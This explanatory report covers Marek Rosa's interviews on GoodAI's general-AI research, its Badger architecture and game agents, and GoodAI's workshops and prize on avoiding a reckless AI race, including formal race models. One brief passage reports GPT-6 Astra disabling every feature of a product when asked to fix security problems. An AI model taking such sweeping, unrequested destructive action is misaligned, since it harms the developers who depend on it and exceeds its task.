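# Marek Rosa's interviews and talks on general AI and the AI race

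## Who is Marek Rosa, and how did he explain paying for general AI with money from games?

Marek Rosa is a Slovak programmer and entrepreneur who runs two companies in Prague. Keen Software House makes video games, mainly Space Engineers, in which players build ships and stations in space. GoodAI, which grew out of the studio, set out to build general AI, a system that can learn to do any task a person can, including tasks its makers did not foresee. Rosa put at least $12 million of his own money into GoodAI, most of it earned from games. Since 2015 he has explained in interviews, talks and blog posts why he pays for this work, how he thinks it could succeed, and what could go wrong if developers race each other to build general AI.

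Rosa started Keen Software House in 2010, he told game developers in the talk *From Programmer to CEO* (2022). The studio's first game, Miner Wars Arena, came out in 2012, according to Infinite Universes' *Keen Software House*, a profile from an exhibition of Czech games. Space Engineers followed in October 2013, and Rosa invited players to celebrate its thirteenth anniversary in his weekly blog, *Marek's Dev Diary* (2026). By September 2015, Space Engineers and a sister game, Medieval Engineers, had together sold about 1.7 million copies, the technology site TNW reported in *Meet the man searching for an A.I. that will solve everything* (2015). Keen Software House later put sales of Space Engineers alone at almost 5 million on a recruitment page.

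Much of Rosa's public writing is still about games. His diary entry for 3 December 2026 opens with an update to Space Engineers 2 that gives the player's enemies jetpacks and grenades.

### General and narrow AI in his terms

Rosa usually explains general AI by contrast with narrow AI. In Radio Prague's *GoodAI’s Marek Rosa Part 1* (2016), he said that narrow AI works well only in the domain its makers trained it for, and gave self-driving cars, insurance software, face recognition and chatbots as examples. He said such a system cannot apply what it learns in one domain to another, ask a person for clarification, or learn gradually by building each skill on the one before. A year later he told the magazine Red Herring that a narrow AI that has mastered chess cannot use that skill to play Go.

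Rosa told prg.ai, a Prague organisation that promotes the city's AI research, that with general AI "we don't know what the task will be" (*Marek Rosa*, 2022). A developer of narrow AI picks a task, trains the system on it and knows how to score the result. Rosa wants a system that adapts to whatever task turns up, or that invents its own tasks and practises on them. He admitted that this makes the final objective very hard to define. Without a clear objective, a backer also has no easy way to tell whether a team is making progress.

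In the same interview, Rosa suggested that general AI may be narrow AI whose one task is to improve learning algorithms. He also said that narrow AI researchers were building tools and hardware that GoodAI needed.

### Where he has spoken

Rosa's longest interview is an 80-minute conversation with the podcaster Nikola Danaylov, but the only written records of it are lists of topics. Danaylov (2017) published one beside the recording in *GoodAI CEO Marek Rosa on the General AI Challenge*, and Rosa (2017) posted a similar one in *My video discussion with Socrates on Singularity Weblog*. ("Socrates" is Danaylov's nickname.) Both lists include Rosa's "goal to maximize humanity's future options", but neither gives his reasoning.

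Other interviews available in full include a Slovak *Forbes* interview, which GoodAI translated as *Forbes Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), and a conversation in a game-studies journal, Kabát (2024), *Games Might Filter Out the Need to Try Everything in Real Life*. AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016) is an article built around long quotations. GoodAI also lists an early 2023 interview about ChatGPT with the Czech news site CzechCrunch.

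| Date | Outlet or event | What survives | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | TNW | Article with quotations | His motives; games as a training ground for AI |
| — | Machine Learning Prague | Slides | General AI and the case for investing in it |
| July 2016 | AI Business | Article with quotations | GoodAI's first public year |
| 2016 | Radio Prague, two parts | Full text | What general AI is; its risks |
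| March 2017 | Singularity Weblog, with Danaylov | Video and audio; topic list | Motives, GoodAI's strategy, its prize competition |
| August 2017 | Red Herring | Full text | Autonomous weapons, safety, the AI race |
| 2018 | Conference talks | Slides or announcements | General AI |
| June 2022 (posted) | Game Access conference, *From Programmer to CEO* | Video and edited transcript | Moving from programming to management |
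| November 2022 | prg.ai | Full text | GoodAI's research and why it is in Prague |
| January 2023 | CzechCrunch, listed by GoodAI | Text, in English | ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | *Forbes* Slovakia, translated by GoodAI | Full text, in English | Regulation, AI characters in games, money |
| December 2024 | *Acta Ludologica*, with Kabát | Full text | Games, work, a resilient civilisation |

Rosa's colleagues sometimes spoke for GoodAI. When GoodAI co-hosted the Human-Level AI conference in Prague, Charles University interviewed GoodAI's chief operating officer, Olga Afanasjeva, and the views in that interview are hers.

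### From a team in the studio to a company

The work began in January 2014, about three months after Space Engineers went on sale. According to TNW, it started with two developers. Rosa first described the project at length on 8 April 2015, in the blog post *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment*. By then the team had 15 computer scientists and engineers and was still part of the games studio. He planned to move them into a separate company because business partners might find it confusing to deal with a game developer.

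Three months later, on 7 July 2015, Rosa (2015) announced the separate company in *Announcing GoodAI*, presenting it as a sister company of Keen Software House with himself as chief executive of both. He wrote that he had invested the $10 million "about a year and a half ago", or around January 2014. Interviewers have sometimes conflated the dates of the investment and the announcement. In 2016 Radio Prague introduced GoodAI as a firm he had launched the previous July, although by 2016 the research was more than two years old.

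Rosa (2016) wrote in January 2016 that the team had grown from 10 people to 30 during 2015, and in August Rosa (2016) still counted 30 researchers. By March 2017 the team had shrunk to about 20, according to Rosa in Singularity Weblog's *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge*, but he did not explain the drop there. A later biography for the conference Rise of AI puts the staff at over 30 again, though that count includes consultants and a second team working on commercial applications.

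### The case for using his own money

Rosa dates his ambition to build general AI to his teens. He told TNW that he got his first computer at about fourteen and came to think that a universal intelligence "can solve everything else for us". He said he chose to make money in games first because games had an established market and AI did not. He described AI to Radio Prague as a form of leverage, because people can work on hard problems one at a time or build a system that copies itself and works on many. Rosa gave these accounts after he had succeeded, and the path was probably less planned than he makes it sound. The timing does fit his account, since he started the AI team almost as soon as he had a hit game.

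He also presented general AI as an investment. In the April 2015 post he imagined an AI that repeatedly redesigns its own hardware and software, each version more capable than the last. Growth would be exponential, he argued, so a dollar put into an AI company could "soon represent a value millions of times larger". In his slides for Machine Learning Prague he made the same pitch more briefly, describing a "high-risk and high-reward" investment with staff as co-owners.

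If success would multiply an investment by a million, the bet is profitable on average whenever the chance of success is better than one in a million. But almost any project passes that test if the promised return is large enough, so the calculation can't be used to choose between GoodAI and a rival, or to judge whether $10 million is anywhere near enough. It also holds only if the company that builds the machine keeps the gains. Rosa added that the team was not doing it just for the money.

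Rosa also had a more ordinary business plan. He expected customers to put GoodAI's "AI brains" into robots and software and pay royalties, with a share going to outside developers of components. He wanted to raise more money later from venture capital and from equity crowdfunding, in which members of the public buy small stakes in a company. Crowdfunding appealed to him because dividends from an AI company could give people an income once automation had taken their jobs. He was in no hurry to do any of this, and promised more of his own money if the project needed it.

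Three years earlier, Rosa had posted *Interview with me* (2012) under a Czech headline that means "How I got an investment of a million euros", so inexperience with investors does not seem to be why he paid for the general AI work himself.

Rosa valued funding the work himself mainly for the freedom it gave him. In 2016 he told AI Business that GoodAI had enough funding "to have the luxury" of basic research, without pressure to turn out a product within a year or two. In 2017 he told Red Herring about a sister company, GoodAI Applied, that would build specific applications without disturbing the researchers. He explained his reasoning most fully in the prg.ai interview, where he said he had wanted to pursue general AI from the start rather than have separate teams work on narrow problems that might one day add up to it. He accepted that this could leave the team "completely stuck for the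 first five years", a risk few outside investors would take.

Some of the players whose purchases had indirectly funded the AI research objected to it. Space Engineers was still unfinished in 2015, and under the July announcement one anonymous commenter wrote that he had paid for a complete game and now expected the studio to abandon it, since it had enough money for its AI research. Rosa had tried to prevent this worry in April by writing that the game teams had more money than they could spend in years. The studio did not abandon the game, and in October 2026 it was still preparing a large update to the original.

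### How far the money went

Ten million dollars was a large sum for the studio, though small for the goal of building general AI. It equals nearly six dollars for every copy of the two games sold by September 2015, and store fees and taxes also had to come out of the sales revenue. Rosa is unlikely to have had the whole sum in cash three months after Space Engineers was released, so the "investment" of January 2014 was probably a commitment that he paid out over years.

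In April 2023 Rosa told *Forbes* that the ten million was spent and that he had added "another two to four million", though he hadn't kept a precise count. He said development was costing about $2 million a year.

At that rate, $10 million would last five years. GoodAI had by then been running for about nine and a quarter years, so $12 to 14 million works out to an average of only $1.3 to 1.5 million a year. The average was lower partly because the team was tiny in 2014. Outside income may also have helped, since GoodAI had a share in an EU-funded robotics project. The $5 million that Rosa pledged in 2017 for the General AI Challenge, a public prize competition, would be more than a third of his total, so he either counted it separately or had paid out only part of it.

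At two million a year, the extra two to four million is one to two years of costs, so the original ten million would have run out roughly between spring 2021 and spring 2022.

In 2021, Rosa had said he was not looking for an investor. When a *Forbes* interviewer reminded him of this two years later, he agreed and explained that GoodAI had then been doing fundamental research, searching for an architecture that could scale up to general AI, and had nothing to sell. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, had changed this. GoodAI could now use OpenAI's GPT models to build autonomous agents, programs that plan and act towards a goal without a person directing each step, and put them into a game as characters. Rosa was in San Francisco to gauge the market when he gave the interview, and he wanted $10 million to $20 million.

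At the 2023 rate of spending, that sum would last five to ten years. In practice it would run out sooner, because he wanted to use it to scale up beyond what he could afford.

Rosa told *Forbes* that commercialisation had been his "real goal with GoodAI". The 2015 royalty plan gives this some support, but his other statements fit it less well. Five months earlier, he had told prg.ai that GoodAI was still in its fundamental research stage, and that researchers should choose projects because nobody else is doing them, not because the work could make money. In 2024 he told Kabát that he had founded GoodAI to do basic research. The most likely reading is that he always expected to sell something eventually, and had reason to stress this to *Forbes* because he was looking for investors in San Francisco.

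John Carmack, the programmer behind the game Doom, took the opposite view of outside money. He also moved from games to general AI and could have paid for the work himself. He raised $20 million from investors anyway, because he thought that owing money to other people would keep him focused, according to The Decoder's *John Carmack's general artificial intelligence startup gets $20 million*. (His start-up, Keen, is unrelated to Rosa's studio.) On Carmack's view, the lack of pressure that Rosa called a luxury is a risk. GoodAI's history partly supports both views. The team spent years on its own architecture, which Rosa said in 2022 had not yet "reaped practical results", and an investor might have stopped it sooner. But when Rosa decided that GPT-3 had shown a better way, he could redirect the whole company without persuading outside backers, because the money at stake was his own.

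Money alone could not get Rosa the researchers he wanted. He told prg.ai that GoodAI needed people with a very specific profile, that few of them lived in Prague, and that most already had careers they would not leave. GoodAI therefore offered grants to researchers elsewhere. The fund totaled $300,000, according to *GoodAI grant for Tomáš Mikolov*, an announcement from CIIRC, the Prague institute whose researcher won the first award.

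The other limit was scale. For a team of 20, its size in 2017, $2 million a year comes to $100,000 per person for salaries, offices and computing combined. A budget that size can pay for small experiments and for software built on another company's model, but not for training a model like GPT-3.

Rosa hoped in 2023 that the new game, AI People, would bring in revenue, and said it would "certainly" come out that year. In December 2024 he described it as still in development and mentioned no investor. He had told *Forbes* that if GoodAI did reach general AI, it would be thanks to GPT systems "that we didn't invent".

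## How did he say general AI would be built, and how close did he think it was?

GoodAI originally planned to design its own AI without depending on anyone else's systems. Rosa told Radio Prague in 2016 that it would start with very few abilities and learn the rest. He called the abilities it would need from the moment it first ran "intrinsic skills", and compared them to the DNA and working neurons of a newborn child. They had to include a drive to keep learning.

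### The School for AI

The AI would learn in GoodAI's "School for AI", a simulated world where it would face one task after another. One early task was the video game Pong, which the AI reportedly learned to play by itself. At this stage the teachers could not explain anything in words, so they could only show the AI patterns and send it signals, such as a reward, a punishment or a measure of error. The AI would then try different models of what it had been shown until one produced the behaviour the teachers wanted. Rosa expected teaching to become much easier once the AI understood language, because a sentence can convey far more than a reward.

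The curriculum included the skill of learning. Rosa argued that a system that gets better at learning faces "practically no limits" on what it could eventually solve.

Radio Prague introduced GoodAI's roadmap as a plan to build general AI "within as little as 10 years". The wording is the interviewer's, but Rosa himself later spoke of "our ten-year plan". The ten years ended between early 2024 and the end of 2026, depending on whether they began with the first research in January 2014, the public launch in July 2015 or the interview.

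In August 2017 Rosa told Red Herring that the next step was to demonstrate gradual learning. He meant that an AI should learn new skills without forgetting old ones, build each on what it already knows, and recombine them to handle unfamiliar problems. A child who can count learns addition faster, and can still count afterwards. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they are trained on a new one, because the training changes the connections that stored the old skill. GoodAI had made gradual learning the subject of a round of its General AI Challenge. Since Rosa still called it the next step, he presumably did not think his own school had achieved it.

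GoodAI wanted this schooling to lead to an AI "capable of designing other AIs", which Rosa called meta-AI. The goal follows from teaching an AI how to learn, since a system that keeps improving how it learns may end up designing better learners than itself. The hard part of the plan is choosing lessons that would take an AI from playing Pong to designing another AI, and Rosa did not tell either interviewer what those lessons would be.

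### How Badger was supposed to work

GoodAI's most developed answer was an architecture called Badger. *BADGER* (Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2019) sets out the design, and Rosa explained it more plainly in the prg.ai interview *Marek Rosa*. Normally a researcher picks a learning algorithm and uses it to train a neural network on a task. GoodAI wanted Badger to discover the learning algorithm too.

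A Badger agent is a single "brain" made of many small units called experts. Every expert runs the same policy, a neural network with the same connections. The network takes in what the expert observes, the messages it receives and the contents of its memory, and produces new messages and an updated memory. Only the memories differ between experts. Rosa compared the experts to neurons, which share the same DNA but are in different states at any moment. The experts need some initial difference, because identical experts with identical inputs would always behave identically. The team tried giving them random starting memories or different inputs.

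Training runs in two loops. In the inner loop, which is like the agent's lifetime, the policy stays fixed and the agent can adapt only by passing messages between experts and changing their memories. In the outer loop, which is like evolution, the training procedure adjusts the shared policy after many lifetimes on many tasks so that the next generation of agents adapts faster.

The paper's "guessing game" shows both loops at a small scale. The agent has to find three hidden numbers. After each guess, only one of its three experts receives an error signal, which measures how far off the guess was.

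In a simplified round, each expert is responsible for one number. The hidden numbers are 4, 7 and 1, and the first guess is 5, 5, 5. The guesses are off by 1, 2 and 4, so the total error is 7. The second expert raises its guess to 6, and the total error falls to 6. The expert that receives the error sends the others a message that it has fallen. The second expert has a memory of raising its guess, so it raises it again. The other two run the same policy but have no such move in memory, so they respond differently to the same message. The outer loop has to find both this strategy and the meaning of the messages, since nobody programmed them. It does this by favouring policies whose agents end up close to the hidden numbers.

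The agents learned to play. When the team scored only the last guess, the agent's outputs swung back and forth and hit the targets at the final step. When the team rewarded speed, the agent went to the targets as fast as it could and stayed there. A more flexible version, trained on games with three to six numbers, could play games with up to ten and did better than if it had ignored the extra numbers. An ordinary network with a fixed set of outputs can't do this without changes to its design. On a related task, performance kept improving as the team added more experts than the agent had trained with.

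These were all toy tasks, though, and Rosa and colleagues wrote that their trained policies were probably "very task-specific" and would not work outside the tasks they had trained on. A learning algorithm that can only learn to guess numbers is still narrow AI. The team hoped to get further with a better training world, as simple as possible but demanding enough to force general intelligence to emerge. Rosa had given the School for AI much the same job three years earlier. The paper does not specify such a world in any detail.

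By November 2022 Badger still had no practical results. Rosa told prg.ai that its main benefit so far was a common language for talking about general AI. He said the harshest criticism had been that GoodAI had not shown Badger to be more efficient than the alternatives. He answered that adding experts should make an agent more capable, and that GoodAI planned experiments to show this. Even a good result would have answered only part of the criticism, because large language models were also improving with size, and on far harder tasks.

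### How ChatGPT changed his estimate

Rosa was interested in language models before ChatGPT came out. GoodAI lists an October 2022 interview about what they could do for games, and a month later he told prg.ai that the team had recently switched its own game characters to them. But in that conversation he described language models as part of a game project and Badger as the route to general AI.

The prg.ai interview, *Marek Rosa*, appeared on 21 November 2022, nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it Rosa described GoodAI's research as "still at the beginning". Within weeks he told a Czech news site, in GoodAI's *CzechCrunch Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), that ChatGPT was "just a step before general AI". The first remark was about his own company's work and the second about a rival's product. Even so, ChatGPT had come closer to his goal than GoodAI had in eight years of research.

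Rosa was impressed by the range of text-based tasks that a system built to predict text could handle. He thought it really understood them, and used a detective novel to explain why. A model could guess the ending badly from word patterns alone, or guess it well by working out the characters' motives and how their world works. He believed large models had learned to do the second. He pointed out that ChatGPT could discuss how a car works even though it had never trained on images.

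He also said it could take in only a limited amount of text at once, had no long-term memory and could not look things up. He said it stated falsehoods with complete confidence, which he thought OpenAI could fix, though he was unsure why it happened. (A likely reason is that a model trained to produce plausible text will produce a plausible falsehood when it lacks the fact.) He thought it fell short of general AI mainly because it did not work fully autonomously and could not learn from its own mistakes.

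ChatGPT had more in common with Badger than Rosa mentioned. When someone uses a language model, its network is fixed, just as Badger's policy is fixed during the inner loop. The model can adapt within a conversation only through the text it is given. Rosa noted that ChatGPT's answers took the earlier conversation into account. GoodAI had tried to get this kind of adaptation from small experts sending each other messages, while OpenAI got a useful form of it by training one very large network on text.

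In 2016, Rosa had also expected AI to learn in a different order. In his school, an AI would learn from simple signals for a long time before it was ready for language, whereas GPT models learned from language from the start. He was right that an AI would be much easier to instruct once it understood words.

In the April 2023 *Forbes* interview, which GoodAI translated, the interviewer reminded Rosa that his ten-year deadline was approaching. Rosa replied that the plan was achievable because of GPT systems, and that GoodAI would develop general AI on top of them.

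### Characters with a frying pan

GoodAI first built game characters on top of them. Characters in most games follow a script, but GoodAI gave GPT a description of a character's personality, its memories and what it could do in its surroundings. GPT then produced the character's next action, and the game carried it out. Rosa had told prg.ai about an early version in which a player could tell a character to pick up an axe and kill someone. If the character was not in the mood, the player had to persuade, flatter or blackmail it.

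Rosa's favourite example in *Forbes* involved a married couple whose quarrel could end in ways GoodAI had not scripted. The player tells the wife that her husband has kissed another woman. She confronts him, they argue, and she ends up chasing him with a frying pan. In another run, the husband might convince her that the player made the story up, and she chases the player with the pan instead.

Rosa saw the characters as early general agents because they needed long-term memory, goals of their own and the ability to act on their surroundings. He also thought a game was a safe place to develop them, since an agent that fails in a game does far less damage than one that fails while driving a car. For the same reason, GoodAI could sell a product before its agents were fully reliable.

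The argument holds for a character that can only choose from actions the game allows. It is weaker for the other kind of agent Rosa described in the same interview, which uses GPT to write a program, runs it, and prompts GPT for a new version if the program fails. Such a program can affect more than the game unless the developers isolate it. Rosa also admitted that the team was making the characters overreact on purpose, because a wife who takes her time to think is dull to watch, and that this took GoodAI a little away from its long-term research goal.

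### His forecasts at the end of 2026

Rosa made his most testable forecast in his diary on 5 June 2025. He wrote that coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, could handle tasks lasting minutes but not whole days, and he was confident that 2025 would bring the breakthrough. His reason was that the models were already clever enough, but the software around them held them back because it did not make them study the code, test their changes and review the results as an experienced programmer would.

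He was narrowly right about the date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), thought that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and that they could now complete large, long tasks. Willison (2026) dates the turning point a month earlier, to November 2025. Rosa's reason looks weaker, because Karpathy credited better models that stayed coherent for longer, and Willison tied the change to two new ones, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Better tools probably helped, but the models had limited the agents more than Rosa thought.

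The ten-year forecast is harder to judge. Czech Radio's *Je model GPT-6 Astra obecnou AI?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman welcomed the world to the age of general AI when he presented GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Earlier models had overseen much of its training, a partial step towards Rosa's meta-AI. That month OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Czech Radio's *Kdo bude v době AI objevitel* (2026) reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of building on his work and refusing him credit. Navier–Stokes is the sort of problem Rosa had in mind in 2016, when he told Radio Prague that people might take too long to find some scientific answers.

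However, Rosa's definition of general AI covers any task a person can learn, so skill in mathematics and programming is not enough to show that a system meets it. Petr Koubský, science editor of the Czech newspaper Deník N, told Czech Radio that GPT-6 Astra was probably the best AI available but that the world is more complex than those two fields. The podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), recorded in July, makes a similar point about the models then available. It describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop and deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the gap between such messy work and tidy tasks among the biggest open questions in forecasting general AI.

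In 2023 Rosa saw that ChatGPT could not learn from its mistakes. That gap had also partly closed by May 2025, when he was using coding agents that tested their own work and fixed what failed. But gradual learning requires more than correcting mistakes during a task, because the agent must keep the lesson and use it in later tasks.

Rosa's guess of "as little as 10 years" was a good one for the field but a poor one for GoodAI. Many researchers would have found it wildly optimistic in 2016, but by late 2026 a co-founder of a leading developer could announce general AI without sounding absurd. OpenAI and Anthropic built the systems that came closest, with no visible influence from the School for AI or Badger.

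### What became of AI People and GoodAI's research

AI People, the game with the GPT characters, took longer than Rosa had promised. He told *Forbes* in April 2023 that it was basically finished. GoodAI presented it to the public a year later and scheduled an early test version for 19 September 2024 (GoodAI, *AI People Alpha Release Date Announced*, 2024). Updates that winter let the characters run on a player's own computer and improved their long-term memory, according to GoodAI's *AI in Games*.

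On 30 April 2025 the company closed the game indefinitely and offered refunds. GoodAI's *AI People Entered the Closed Phase* (2025) told players that the project was "very much alive" and that the team wanted to make it more engaging and meaningful. Three weeks later Rosa wrote that the team was redesigning the gameplay and the technology. He wanted characters with clearer goals and distinct personalities, whose actions would set off chains of events lasting hours or weeks. That suggests unscripted quarrels were not enough to make a good game.

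He was building the new prototype with coding agents from other companies, and felt that he could do in a day what used to take weeks. By June the team was considering an agent of its own for the job. In a September 2026 entry, Rosa wrote about computer-controlled enemies in Space Engineers 2 that warn their allies, retreat when hurt and look for new cover. He doesn't mention AI People in that entry or in his entry for 29 October.

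Other developers' experience has since supported part of his case for games. Willison (2026) described a team that lets AI agents build a game with very little supervision, and found it hard to imagine doing the same for software where failures matter more. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra to fix security problems, the model switched off every feature of the product, a failure that in a game wastes some of the developers' time.

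GoodAI moved its own agents from games to drones. Rosa had told prg.ai in 2022 that the company was starting to explore drones. In *Prometheus*, Rosa (2025) announced that four engineers had built two prototypes in four months. The prototypes fly indoors without a pilot or GPS. A language model running in the cloud receives a goal and a text description of what the drone sees, and replies with commands such as "take off" or "move to this point". Separate software on the drone carries out the commands. Rosa wanted to move the model onto the drone and then have several drones share maps and divide up the work. He traced the project partly to GoodAI's years of research on language-model agents and multi-agent systems, but did not mention Badger. In June, GoodAI (2026) announced a second prototype and was looking for fire brigades, construction companies and industrial inspectors to try the drones,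 as it had been the previous November.

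## What did Rosa and GoodAI propose for avoiding an AI race?

GoodAI was trying to build general AI when Rosa began warning about an AI race, a competition to build it first. In August 2017, a week after GoodAI joined an open letter against autonomous weapons, he told Red Herring that companies might be so intent on creating the first general AI that they neglect safety "in favor of faster deployment". He thought competition and the market could tempt even well-known developers with good intentions to release a powerful system before checking that it was safe and had the right values.

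When GoodAI made the problem the subject of a prize competition, it added a second worry, that only "a selected few" would share the benefits. Easing one worry can worsen the other. A developer years ahead of its rivals has time to be careful, but it can also keep the gains. Evenly matched developers are more likely to spread the gains, but they have more reason to skip precautions.

### The Prague and Tokyo workshops

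GoodAI founded the AI Roadmap Institute in December 2016 to compare routes to general AI and map possible futures. The institute held its first workshop on the AI race at GoodAI's Prague office on 29 May 2017. The six participants were four people from GoodAI, one from Masaryk University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They wrote the report, *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017). Rosa was not among them, but he summarised their conclusions on his blog.

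The group worked with roadmaps, diagrams of how events might unfold. One covered the years before general AI exists and placed companies, governments and risk factors along a timeline. The other, which GoodAI had drawn beforehand, started when a first company builds general AI and followed the choices that company and others could make, with the outcomes marked in traffic-light colours. The participants soon found that a roadmap depends on how near its maker thinks general AI is. They asked what plan would suit a 25% chance of success within 15 years and a 75% chance of it taking 15 to 400 years. They suggested starting with problems that matter on either timescale, such as understanding why an AI system behaves as it does, because developers can work on these together whatever date they expect.

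Rosa and GoodAI also proposed that developers begin with cooperation that costs them little commercially, such as training people jointly, and build trust from there. Alliances would stay open to newcomers, who could join gradually. Safety research would be public, and anyone could get help with it through "a kind of 'AI safety helpline'" without revealing who they were or what they were building.

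Rosa attended the second workshop, in Tokyo on 13 October 2017. Fourteen people took part, including Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, Danit Gal of Peking University and a journalist from *Scientific American*. Rosa (2017) wrote in *Report from the AI Race Avoidance Workshop, Tokyo* that he had coauthored the full report, which he signed with Afanasjeva and Millership.

The participants in Tokyo questioned whether anyone should try to avoid the race. They reasoned that competition helps people focus and brings out the best solutions, so it might be better "to manage or guide it". GoodAI later dropped "avoidance" from the name of its competition. The report compares work on the race to insurance, a way of preventing bad futures without having to agree on the best one. It also says that coming second has to be acceptable. To achieve this, it suggests that every developer imagine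 someone else will win, since they would then all write rules that are fair to the losers. This thought experiment is a good test of a set of rules, but it gives a developer that expects to win little reason to accept them. Rosa and colleagues pointed out that such a developer may be wrong.

They also listed their assumptions, each with its opposite. One was that general AI would take a large, well-funded project with heavy infrastructure, and its opposite was that a few key insights would matter most and could come from a small group. GoodAI's whole plan depended on a small group being enough, but the history of large language models supports the assumption that a large project is needed.

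### Why knowing more about rivals can make a race worse

Both workshop reports cite *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models the race mathematically. Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. If the winner's safety is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes a level of enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

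If two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 1, they score 0.5 and 0.2 when both take full precautions, and the stronger team wins safely. But if the weaker team knows this, it can cut its safety to 0.6 and take the lead. The stronger team then cuts its safety in reply, and so on. They stop when the stronger team has cut its safety to 0.3. Its score is then 1.2, which the weaker team could match only by taking no precautions, and that would make a disaster certain. The stronger team still wins, but now with a 70% chance of disaster.

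With less information the same teams would have been more careful. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Disaster risk for this pair | Average risk over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 42% |

This is a serious objection to GoodAI's faith in transparency. The Tokyo report urged developers to be "as transparent as possible in our own roadmaps and motivations", without distinguishing between the two. Being open about motives can build trust and so reduce enmity, and in the model, halving the enmity between these two teams lowers the risk from 70% to 40%. But sharing a roadmap also lets rivals see how close they are.

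Afanasjeva and colleagues cited the model when they warned that some kinds of cooperation "might seem intuitive" but still make AI development less safe. They did not say which kinds. In *AI Race Avoidance* (Rosa, 2017), Rosa listed the best level of transparency as an open question.

The objection doesn't always hold. If the weaker team's capability were 0.5 instead of 1.2 and both teams knew it, the stronger team could take full precautions and still win. If the stronger team knew only its own capability, it would still run a 25% risk of disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* extends the model to races in which a higher score improves a team's odds without guaranteeing victory. In these races, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead greatly improves a team's odds of winning. Otherwise, public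 knowledge is safer.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that immediately publish every finding about capabilities. None of them can get ahead, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Armstrong's teams, by contrast, race when they know each other's strength because they cannot copy it. Gan adds that real laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

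The safety helpline avoids most of this trouble, because a developer can use it without showing its progress to anyone. But it does nothing to slow research. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making each of them use a quarter of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, lowers that to about 54%, while a common limit on the pace of research lowers it to about 4%. GoodAI's proposals therefore seem to have left out the most important measure, a limit on pace, though Gan's numbers come from an illustrative scenario and aren't forecasts.

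### What the General AI Challenge paid for

GoodAI launched the General AI Challenge in February 2017 and promised $5 million in prizes "over the coming years", according to GoodAI's *General AI Challenge*. In the first round, which was technical, entrants had to build an agent that could learn gradually while it exchanged data with a test environment and received feedback. More than 500 people registered, but only 13 submitted entries, and eight of those entries included an agent. None of the agents completed all the test tasks. In *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017), Rosa announced that there was no winner and that four finalists, one of them a former NASA astronaut, would share a $7,000 prize for the best idea.

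The second round, "Solving the AI Race", ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. GoodAI asked for policies, strategies or ways of analysing the race, and received 59 entries. Its staff made an anonymous shortlist, and a panel that included Rosa gave each entry 0 to 3 points for impact, feasibility, acceptance, integrity and novelty. "Acceptance" meant how likely the companies and governments involved were to agree to an idea. Afanasjeva and colleagues had originally planned a separate prize for this, with industry leaders as judges.

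Six entries shared $15,000. Three received $3,000 each:

- Kesavan Athimoolam, for proposals on mitigating the problems of the race
- Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, for a classification of global solutions to the AI safety problem
- Ehrik Aldana, for a theory of how countries coordinate on AI

Aldana's theory concerned the benefits and harms that countries expect from AI, their capacity to develop it, and how the gains are distributed. Two of the runners-up, who received $2,000 each, had more practical suggestions. Gordon Worley wanted developers to prevent races by regulating themselves. Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho proposed a guild that would organise AI engineers rather than the companies that employ them. The third runner-up, David Klimek, offered a framework for managing the risks as general AI emerges.

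The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution. In *Solving the AI Race finalists* (Rosa, 2018), Rosa said the next round would probably set concrete targets and test how well solutions held up. The judge Roman Yampolskiy invited the winners to submit papers to a special issue of a scientific journal, and five of them discussed their ideas at a conference that August. GoodAI's accounts do not mention any company or government adopting a proposal.

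The next round never took place. GoodAI's later summary, *General AI Challenge*, lists two rounds and 72 entries. The prizes come to $22,000, less than half a percent of the $5 million pledge. A prize fund pays out only for results, and the first round produced no winner, but the second round still offered very little for a problem that GoodAI considered potentially catastrophic. Because the prizes were so small, the pledge also barely affects the $12 million to $14 million Rosa has said he spent on GoodAI. The company's next contest, a 2019 partnership with Cambridge, offered $10,000 for AI systems that could pass intelligence tests designed for animals, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Animal AI Olympics Tests AI on Intelligence Tasks for Crows and Chimps*.

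### The 2018 talks

Rosa spoke about the ethics of AI at the SingularityU Czech Summit, and GoodAI announced him as a speaker at an Aspen Institute conference called Humanity Disrupted. The notices of these events in GoodAI's *AI Policy and Society* give only their subjects.

There is a fuller record of a Berlin workshop that GoodAI organised with the Aspen Institute Germany and the Estonian embassy. Rosa attended, along with people from Microsoft and the German armed forces' planning office. According to GoodAI's *Report from Future with AI Workshop, Berlin* (2018), the participants looked for reasons to cooperate. Individuals might sign up to a digital "bill of rights", while companies and states would want a share of the wealth and knowledge that AI could create. The second idea is weak on its own, because the same wealth draws companies and states into a race. It works only if they prefer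 a secure share to a gamble on winning everything.

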